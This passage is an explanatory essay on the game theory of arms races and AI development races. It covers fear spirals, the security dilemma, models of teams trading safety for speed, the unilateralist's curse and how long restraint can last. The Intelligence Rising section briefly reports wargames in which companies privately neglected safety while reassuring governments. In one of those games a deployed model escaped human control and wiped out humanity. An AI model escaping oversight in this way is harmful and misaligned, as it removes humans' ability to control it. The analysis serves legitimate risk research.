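In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. Even if the burglar is sure that the householder means no harm, he may fear that the householder expects to be shot at and will shoot first for that reason. Each further layer of guessing gives both of them another reason to shoot.

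Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, had already asked whether this could happen to two rational players who fully understood their predicament. He was looking for a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows because each side fears what the other fears. The effect couldn't start if the householder and the burglar both knew for certain that neither would ever shoot, by choice or by mistake. In Schelling's formal model, the initial fear comes from false alarms. A warning system may report an attack that isn't happening, so each side knows that the other might attack in error, which makes each readier to attack.

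### How a few aggressors can undo everyone's restraint

The initial fear can also come from a few people who want the gun. Suppose a large group meets in pairs, with a gun on the table between each pair. Ten per cent always reach for it. The rest would rather leave it alone, but each waits only if they are sure enough that the other person will wait too. Rose needed to be 75 per cent sure earlier, and in this group the thresholds are spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent. Nobody can tell what sort of person they are facing, but everyone knows these proportions.

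At best, 90 per cent of people will wait. But a fifth of those who would rather wait need to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other side will wait too, so they reach for the gun, which leaves 72 per cent waiting. Everyone can work this out, so people who need to be more than 72 per cent sure also reach, which leaves 40 per cent. Even the most trusting people need to be 50 per cent sure, so in the end nobody waits.

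The table shows the share of people who wait at each round of this reasoning, and compares it with the share in two other groups.

| Round | 10% always reach, thresholds 50–100% | 1% always reach, thresholds 50–100% | 10% always reach, thresholds 30–80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 72% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 93% | 90% |
| 3 | 0% | 85% | 90% |
| 4 | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 90% |
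| 6 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

People can go through all the rounds in their heads before anyone acts, so there may be no gradual worsening for an observer to notice.

Cutting the share of aggressors from 10 per cent to 1 per cent only delays the breakdown of restraint by three rounds. With these thresholds, restraint survives only if there are no aggressors and everyone knows it.

Lower thresholds make a much bigger difference. If they run from 30 to 80 per cent, even the most nervous of the ordinary people only need to expect 80 per cent of the group to wait. They can count on 90, so none of them joins the aggressors. This group has as many aggressors as the first, but fear doesn't spread from them because everyone else can tolerate that number. A bad enough scare could still break restraint. If a rumour led everyone to expect only 60 per cent to wait, the share waiting would fall to 54 per cent,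 then 43, then 24, then zero. The turning point is 67.5 per cent. If expectations fall below it, restraint collapses, and if they stay above it, the share waiting recovers to 90 per cent.

### The general condition

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, two countries decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Building costs a country c. A country that builds while its rival holds back gains μ from being ahead, and one that holds back while its rival builds loses d. One country's payoffs are:

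| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −c | μ − c |
| **Hold back** | −d | 0 |

Each country knows its own cost of building but not its rival's. This cost covers more than money. A leader who cares about fighting poverty, for example, gives up more by buying weapons than one who enjoys the prestige of having them. The two costs are drawn independently from the same known range. Every cost in that range is below d, so a country that was sure its rival would build would always build too.

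If a country thinks its rival will build with probability p, it expects a payoff of (1 − p)μ − c from building and −pd from holding back, so it builds if c is less than (1 − p)μ + pd. A country whose cost c is below μ builds even if it is certain that its rival won't. Such countries are the model's committed aggressors, and they are very rare when μ is very small.

Restraint collapses completely under what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition:

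F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c,

where F(c) is the probability that a country's cost is c or less. When μ is tiny, this has a fairly simple meaning. Pick any percentage, say 20. If countries saw a 20 per cent chance that their rival would build, at least 20 per cent of them would have to be nervous enough to build in response. If the same is true of every other percentage, each level of fear produces enough building to justify itself, and the only equilibrium is an arms race with probability one. This holds for any μ above zero, so making aggressors rarer doesn't help.

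If the condition fails anywhere, and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some countries hold back. The condition holds for some of the groups in the earlier table and fails for others. When thresholds run from 50 to 100 per cent, a 20 per cent chance that the other person will reach leads 46 per cent of people to reach. With thresholds from 30 to 80 per cent and a 15 per cent chance, the only people who reach are the 10 per cent who would have done so anyway.

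The result depends on how uncertain the countries are about each other. The condition holds if costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, and it fails if both countries know that their costs almost certainly lie close to a moderate figure. Fear can spread in this way only if each country is unsure of the other's cost, so removing the doubt about one of them could be enough to prevent it.

### When talking helps

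Baliga and Sjöström show that countries can learn something from exchanging messages, because they differ in how much they want to match what the other side does. There are good reasons to expect talk to achieve nothing. Countries give nothing up by making promises, nobody enforces them, and every country wants its rival to hold back, regardless of its own plans. An aggressor would therefore give the same assurances as everyone else.

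In the equilibrium they construct, each country declares itself a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to build. Most countries have fairly high costs and sincerely say "dove". The aggressors and the countries closest to them also say "dove", because a rival that trusts them is more likely to stay unarmed. Only the moderately tough countries say "hawk". A moderately tough country is willing to hold back, but it badly wants to avoid doing so alone, and by saying "hawk" it finds out exactly what its rival will do:

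- If both say "hawk", both hold back, since an aggressor would have said "dove".
- If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build.
- If both say "dove", the peaceful majority hold back and the aggressors build.

This works because fear spreads through the moderately tough countries. Once they have identified themselves, only the aggressors and the peaceful majority remain, with a gap between them like the one that protected the group with lower thresholds.

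For example, suppose d is 10, μ is 0.01, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 5. Only one country in 500 is then a committed aggressor, but without talk every country builds. The model's equations imply that in the equilibrium with talk, both countries hold back in about 84 per cent of meetings. Both build in about 9 per cent, and in the other 7 per cent one country arms while a trusting rival stays unarmed.

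That last figure can't fall to zero while aggressors exist. Any equilibrium in which an arms race isn't certain must let aggressors sometimes take advantage of peaceful countries, because aggressors will never reveal themselves. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. Hitler signed it without intending to keep it. The risk is still worth taking for peaceful countries if aggressors are rare enough, and the chance of an arms race approaches zero as μ does.

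The theorem shows only that talk can work. There is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear, and one in which talk prevents an arms race only about half the time. Nothing in the mathematics ensures that countries settle on the best one. People may also stir up fear on purpose. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that extremists might riot in one country to frighten the other's leader into arming. In later work, they analyse how a third party can manipulate a conflict between two others.

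### The security dilemma

The thresholds in these examples were made up. How much trust a real country needs depends partly on its weapons and geography. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied this connection through the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. Suppose Rose puts on a bulletproof vest. She may only want to survive a stray bullet, but Colin sees that she now has less to fear from a fight over the gun. If he responds by moving his chair closer to the table, Rose feels less safe than she did without the vest. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes this as the rational foundation of Jervis's "spiral model", which explains how states that seek only security can end up as competitors.

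Jervis argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that how bad the dilemma is depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether people can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Together, these two factors produce four possible worlds.

| | Offensive and defensive moves look alike | Offensive and defensive moves look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking is easier** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm in ways that threaten others, and waiting is risky | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor still has a good chance of winning |
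| **Defending is easier** | States alarm one another, but each can become safe without making the others very unsafe | Safest: states can protect themselves without frightening anyone |

The gun belongs in the top left corner because its first holder can threaten everyone else, and nobody can tell whether that person took it for self-defence or robbery. If there were thick steel screens on the table instead, people could take them without causing much alarm.

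In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, making attack easier raises d, the loss from being caught unprepared, so a country needs more confidence before it will hold back. When offensive and defensive moves look alike, a peaceful country can't reassure its rival by choosing defensive weapons. This second problem may apply to AI. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are closely integrated and often work in identical ways. Inspectors trying to tell these uses apart would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

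A state that is hard to attack may still struggle to convince others that it is peaceful. Montgomery (2006) points out in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defence has the advantage, all states tend to choose defensive weapons, so a rival learns little about a state's intentions from seeing them. The state then has to make large concessions to show that it means well. He concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offence and defence look different and neither has the advantage.

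Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because the people caught in them don't understand them, which means that teaching leaders about the danger could help. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders understand their situation perfectly and still arm. They need better information about their rival, or a way to get it by talking.

### A safe first strike

Striking first offers the greatest advantage when it can destroy the other side's means of hitting back. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) calls this a "safe first strike". Nuclear powers can hide missiles in submarines, so an attacker has to expect retaliation. Bostrom worries that technology could have made such forces much harder to protect. Two countries that wanted peace could then each come to believe that war was likely and that they could survive only by striking first.

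The less retaliation a country expects, the less fear it takes to make it strike first. Suppose it loses 10 if its rival attacks first, but can prevent that attack by striking first, in which case it loses c. If it thinks the chance of an attack is p, it expects to lose 10p by waiting, so striking first is better when p is above c/10. If the rival's submarines can still do enough damage to make c equal to 9, the country has to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming before it strikes. If it can destroy nearly all the forces the rival would retaliate with, and c falls to 1, it needs to be only just over 10 per cent sure. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side has more reason to suspect an attack when it knows the other would strike on so little suspicion.

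A safe first strike can also turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain from removing a rival for good is larger than c, a country would attack even a rival it trusted completely. The kind of talk that Baliga and Sjöström describe then no longer helps, because it only works on countries that would hold back if they felt safe. They say that their results on communication don't apply to the start of a war when the perceived advantage of moving first is large.

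Researchers disagree about whether AI could produce a safe first strike against a nuclear power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that it won't. An attacker would have to find and destroy every weapon in an enormously complex operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. But Karl Mueller observes in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a frightened government might attack even if Fearon is right about the engineering.

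### Intelligence Rising

A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising puts people in a similar position. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Four teams usually represent the United States, China and a large technology company from each country. Outside conferences, most games had 8 to 12 players.

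Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to use its capacity for AI research. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they may keep their moves secret. A facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. Research leads up a tree of technologies toward "radically transformative AI", which would change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system must roll dice to find out whether it is safe. Each team has its own way to win, but everybody can also lose.

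The facilitators describe patterns but don't count how often most of them occurred. Companies usually raced each other, and told governments that safety was vital while neglecting it in private. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The facilitators think the runner-up felt justified because nobody had promised that states without the technology would keep their independence, so a rival's success looked like a threat to its existence. The people with knives in the gun room have the same reason to strike early.

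Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together. When they did, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it would comply or cheat, and cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. A build-up of cyber power, which teams could hide, tended to be more destabilising than a build-up of troops and weapons, which everyone could see.

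In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy a chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced systems, and those games often went better. So restraint may be easier while those systems are still some way off.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which, according to the moderator, made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The teams distrusted each other and put their resources into making AI more capable, leaving little for safety. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

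Games like this can show that people who understand a danger may still bring it about. Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and in at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players also made moves that a table with two choices leaves out, such as stealing the leader's research. Theft was one of the most common events and often wiped out a lead that a team had spent the whole game building.

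The games can't show how likely any of this is in reality. As TIME notes, the designers believe very powerful AI is coming soon and will probably be dangerous, and they built this view into the rules. The players also have winning conditions to meet and nothing real to lose, and they can break a promise on the final turn without suffering for it later. A government deciding whether to deploy an AI would have to live with the consequences.

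The evidence also comes from a few people. The three facilitators whose recollections Gruetzemacher and colleagues report helped design the game, ran it, judged the moves and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these limits and would like other teams to build and run their own versions. Most players came from Europe and North America, so the observation that "China" tended to act more consistently than "the United States" may reflect how Westerners imagine China more than how China behaves.

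Some officials have run similar exercises with better information. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process in which officials played the roles of the United States and China to see how an AI race might unfold. The details are classified, and Sullivan won't say how the exercises ended.

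## How the number of rivals, their positions and their knowledge change the risk

Rose and Colin are evenly matched, and each has only one opponent. A real race may have many competitors, some further ahead than others, and none of them may know exactly how far the rest have got. An early model of the race to build AI allows for all of this.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum of µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

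For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 that takes every precaution scores 0.2. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.9 that takes half the precautions and scores 0.4. The winner's AI then has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the careful team's precautions make no difference because it lost.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 0.1, that gain is ten times the largest possible difference in skill. If µ is 10, dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

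A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. On this scale, the payoffs in the gun table give an enmity of only about 0.18, because an explosion there is much worse than losing the gun.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

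s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams take a fifth of the precautions, and the chance is 80 per cent. Each extra team makes it less likely that any given team's carelessness will matter, so all of them become more careless.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

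If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety level is x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the fewest precautions. A weak team wins only when all the others are even weaker, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its carelessness, and a small gain in speed is worth a lot to it.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap, ∆, between the two best teams. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety below s − ∆, so winning is worth less than s − ∆ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore holds back only if the leader's safety is no higher than ∆/e. With an enmity (e) of 1 and a lead (∆) of 0.3, the leader can take only 30 per cent of the possible precautions without being overtaken, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

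The paper's formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Teams that know nothing about their own strength or their rivals' are at least as safe as teams that know something. Without that knowledge, all teams take the same precautions, which suit an average race. Once they learn more, a team that finds it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, cuts its precautions. A team with a long lead can be more careful, but its extra care doesn't make up for the added danger in close races.

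More knowledge can also reduce the risk. In the table's third row, two teams are safer when they know both capabilities than when each knows only its own. The same is true at the gun table's enmity of 0.18. With two teams and µ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 44 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 17 per cent if both know everything.

The result also depends on the teams choosing their precautions once, at the same moment. Each team learns how capable its rivals are but never sees how careful they are, so it can't respond to a rival that slows down or make a deal with it. Teams also can't decide against building the AI, since somebody always wins. The safest case requires teams not to know their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It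 becomes less plausible as teams get closer to building AI.

#### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Information can have the opposite effect if rivals can react to it. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms developing a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. Each can stop for good at any time. If each firm learns immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, they may never stop, and if they never do, disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would gain little, because its rival would carry on for a long time before finding out.

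Faster news about a rival doesn't always help here either. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be reckless and never stop. If neither trusts the other much, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, both may stop immediately, but somewhat faster news can prevent this, because each firm then loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If the news becomes faster still, stopping immediately is stable again.

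Secrecy about capabilities also makes restraint harder to sustain when firms can respond to each other by pausing and restarting, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, firms can hide their progress for a fixed time before deploying it. The longer this delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts.

These findings are compatible with the 2013 result. A team that learns how capable a rival is can tell how close the race is, and fear may lead it to cut corners. But if it learns that a rival has stopped, it has a reason to stop as well. Inspectors would probably do the most good if they could confirm that rivals had stopped without revealing how close behind those rivals were.

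### More competitors

In the 2013 model, adding teams always increases the danger when everyone knows all the capabilities, because it is likely to narrow the gap between the best two teams. It also increases the danger when nobody knows any capability, unless the teams are already taking every precaution. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. In the last two rows of the table, the risk falls from 5 to 4 per cent as the number of teams rises from two to five, because only weak teams cut corners in those rows and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps.

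Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In his model, each AI company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier, but if there are N companies, it counts only one Nth of the extra danger, since the rest falls on its competitors. So each company races harder as N grows, provided the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on N. If each new company adds a danger of its own, the companies may slow down as N grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

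In Gan's main example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition in the model to fit that speed. The example therefore shows how much a common limit might achieve if the scenario were right, but it isn't evidence for the scenario itself.

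The two models give different results when competitors are equally capable. In the 2013 model, if everyone knows that the two best teams are level, the winner takes no precautions at all, because even a tiny cut in safety could decide the race. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish all their findings stay level and slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together. They can't gain a lead by going faster, because their rivals get every advance too. Equality is therefore dangerous only when a reckless team can still pull ahead. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some of their work private.

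### When the most optimistic person decides

A large group can be dangerous even if nobody in it is competing. Suppose the people at the table want only what is best for everyone, and each would pick up the gun only if sure that it was safe. It isn't safe, but each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one person takes the gun is 1 − 0.95^N, where N is the number of people. This comes to 19 per cent for the four people in the room, 23 per cent for five, and 64 per cent for twenty.

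The unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), arises whenever any one member of a group can act for all of them. In the paper's model, an action has a true value, and each person's estimate equals that value plus a random error. Estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so the average estimate of a large group is very accurate. But the action goes ahead if even one estimate is positive, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise further above the true value as the group grows. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly estimating it as positive, and a group of four acts about half the time.

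The name comes from the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner of an auction to have overestimated the prize's value. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. He reportedly expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

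The 64 per cent figure depends on people making mistakes independently. If all twenty relied on the same faulty safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would still be 5 per cent. Real rivals probably fall in between, since they read much of the same research but run their own tests.

Mistakes like these can also set off the spiral of fear. Someone who wrongly thinks the gun is safe has the same effect on the others as an aggressor, so in a nervous group a few such people can undo everyone's restraint.

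The curse works in reverse when any one party can block an action. If twenty countries must all ratify a treaty to lock the gun away, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 64 per cent chance of failing.

#### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

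People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve their disagreement, but it takes time, the evidence may be dangerous to share, and people often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

A person can also ask, without talking to anyone, what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If nineteen other competent people have looked at the gun and left it alone, that is evidence against picking it up. In one of the paper's examples, the true value and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and in a group of four, only on an estimate above 1.

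The last option is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they believe a majority would agree. If five people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring taking the gun, and each acts alone, the chance that at least one takes it is 23 per cent. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would keep the chance of a mistake at 5 per cent, however many people there were. A majority vote among the five would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent.

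#### What deference can block

The same rules can stop people from doing good. Suppose an unpopular action is worthwhile, and each of five people has a 40 per cent chance of seeing this. The action happens 92 per cent of the time if anyone may act alone, but only 32 per cent if a majority has to agree.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that the world might not be better off if everyone had followed their principle in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of the officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that the principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church, which they call embarrassing for their argument. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses the concession about history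 against them.

They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. Past societies may also have been so hostile to independent thought that a bias towards acting alone partly corrected for it. That correction would be less useful now that scientists win prizes for originality. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that the curse doesn't affect everyone, because people who know they are fallible already act more cautiously.

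The case for deference is stronger for the gun than it was for Galileo. Someone who wrongly leaves the gun alone can usually pick it up later, but wrongly picking it up may kill everyone. However, a vote among those who can build a dangerous technology leaves out many of the people most likely to object, because people who think it is too dangerous may never learn to build it. A further risk, according to the 2013 draft, is that deference could help groups that are already powerful to coordinate. The public may be better off, for example, if the members of a criminal cartel find it hard to cooperate.

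### Leaders and laggards

The models differ on whether the leader or the laggard is more likely to seize the technology first. In the 2013 model, the most capable team always wins, whatever the teams know. Weaker teams may skip more precautions, but not enough to overtake it. In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic person acts first, whether ahead or behind.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model with pauses, danger arises when the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of what safety researchers know how to control. If the danger is great enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader advances to a certain point and then pauses, while the follower races to catch up. The follower can race without adding danger because only the more advanced firm's technology creates danger. Roussel and colleagues also found a range of values in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, but in their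 model a laggard that wins the race can cause a catastrophe.

#### An experiment with pairs of players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a technological race against one anonymous opponent. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's past choices and current position.

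The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Players earned small amounts in each round:

| Payoff to (you, opponent) | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | (1, 1) | (0.6, 2.4) |
| **You play Unsafe** | (2.4, 0.6) | (2, 2) |

The player who was ahead at the end also won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner, and only the winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

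These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize, and even in the highest-risk group it brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. But if both players in that group always play Unsafe, each can expect about 7 points, compared with 59 if both always play Safe.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe on average 56 per cent of the time, both when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at the higher risk. A player's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict how they played. In a group added later with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. That difference is modest, about a third of a standard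 deviation, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for nationality and other traits. About 69 per cent of the players in that group were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a 60 per cent maximum risk.

The clearest other pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. If someone had just played Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised that chance to about 65 per cent.

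The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who was one step further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, with the chance rising from 50 to about 57 per cent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out what players had done in the first round (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that ignores both players' moves in the previous round also gives a small effect in that direction. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effects of the opponent's last move and of falling behind both fall just short of significance.

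Even a firm result would be hard to apply to states and companies. The setback in this game harms only the winner, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when an accident would kill everyone. The rules also give laggards an unusually good reason to gamble, because they face the risk of a setback only if they catch up. Players who choose Safe are still racing, so nobody can choose to leave the technology alone. The players were also strangers competing for £2 who couldn't talk to each other, whereas governments and companies can negotiate. Those that fall behind can also steal the leader's work or attack it, as teams did in Intelligence Rising.

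## How long restraint can last: the arithmetic

Rivals who leave a dangerous technology alone today may still seize it next year. How long restraint is likely to last depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that restraint breaks, given that it has held so far. The calculation is the same whether a rival gives in out of fear, ambition or a mistaken belief that the technology is safe.

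### The same chance every year

Suppose each rival has a 2 per cent chance of seizing the gun in any year, independent of what the others do. With two rivals, the probability that neither seizes it is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent, in one year, and 0.98^(2t) over t years. This probability falls to one half after about 17 years, which is the half-life of their restraint. With five rivals, the half-life is about 7 years.

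| Rivals | Half-life | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 years | 82% | 36% |
| 2 | 17 years | 67% | 13% |
| 5 | 7 years | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 3 years | 13% | under 0.01% |

If five rivals each have a 2 per cent chance of giving in each year (a made-up figure), their combined chance is about 10 per cent a year. Dividing 70 by that combined percentage gives roughly the number of years until there is an even chance that at least one has given in, which here is 7. The rule works for any small yearly chance, so halving the number of rivals helps about as much as making each of them half as likely to give in.

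If the risk that restraint will end stays constant at about 4% a year, two rivals who have held back for 40 years still have only an even chance of lasting another 17, the same chance they had of lasting 17 years at the start.

### A chance that rises or falls

If the hazard changes over time, the chance that restraint has survived depends on H, the sum of the hazard over all the years so far. That chance is e^(−H), so the half-life comes when H reaches about 0.69. Five rivals, each at a steady 2 per cent, together add about 0.1 to H each year.

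If each rival's yearly chance of giving in doubles every two years, H reaches 0.69 after only 3.5 years, when that chance is nearly 7 per cent. Restraint has about one chance in 8,000 of lasting ten years, compared with 36 per cent if the yearly chance had stayed constant.

If the chance halves every three years instead, H keeps growing but never gets past 0.44. Restraint then has about a 65 per cent chance of never breaking. Most of the danger comes early, so restraint that lasts the first decade will probably last for good.

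The table compares five ways the chance might change for five rivals who each start at 2 per cent. It assumes that the chance changes smoothly rather than once a year.

| Each rival's yearly chance | Half-life | Chance of never breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | 3.5 years | 0 |
| Stays at 2% | 7 years | 0 |
| Halves every 3 years, but levels off at 0.1% | 55 years | 0 |
| Falls to 1/2 after 1 year, 1/3 after 2, 1/4 after 3, and so on | about 950 years | 0 |
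| Halves every 3 years without limit | none | 65% |

Restraint can last for ever only if the hazard falls fast enough for its total to stay finite. In the fourth row the hazard shrinks towards zero, but restraint is still certain to break eventually because the total grows without limit. That matters little if 950 years is long enough. The third row is more worrying in practice, because a lasting risk as small as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mad or mistaken leader brings the half-life down to 55 years.

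For permanent restraint to be more likely than not, each rival's chance of seizing the technology must keep halving. With five rivals, it must halve at least every 4.8 years, while with two, each halving can take almost 12 years.

### Are the rivals independent?

If each of five rivals has a fixed 2 per cent chance of seizing the gun in a given year, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one seizes it that year is 9.6 per cent. That is close to the maximum of 10 per cent, which would apply if no two ever reached for it in the same year. The minimum is 2 per cent, if they always reached together. The half-life is therefore between 6.6 and 34 years. Real rivals live through the same crises and follow the same technical news, so they are probably more likely to give in at the same time, which makes the half-life longer than it would be if they acted independently.

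But one rival's behaviour can also change another's 2 per cent annual chance. Suppose that a scare in one year out of ten raises every rival's chance to 10 per cent for that year. The half-life for five rivals then falls from 6.9 years to 5.1. It falls because the average risk is higher, not because the rivals' risks rise in the same year. If the same extra risk were spread evenly over all years and the rivals were independent, the half-life would be slightly shorter, at 4.9 years.

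Observers also don't know the true hazard. Suppose they think it equally likely that all five rivals are calm, with a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent each, or that all five are jumpy, with 3.5 per cent each. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance that restraint lasts 20 years is 32 per cent instead of 13. If it does, the observers can be about 95 per cent sure that the rivals are calm, and their estimate of each rival's yearly chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. A long record of restraint is therefore evidence that the hazard is low, but not that anybody has become calmer, since each rival's chance stays constant in this example.

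### Punishment and the move that prevents it

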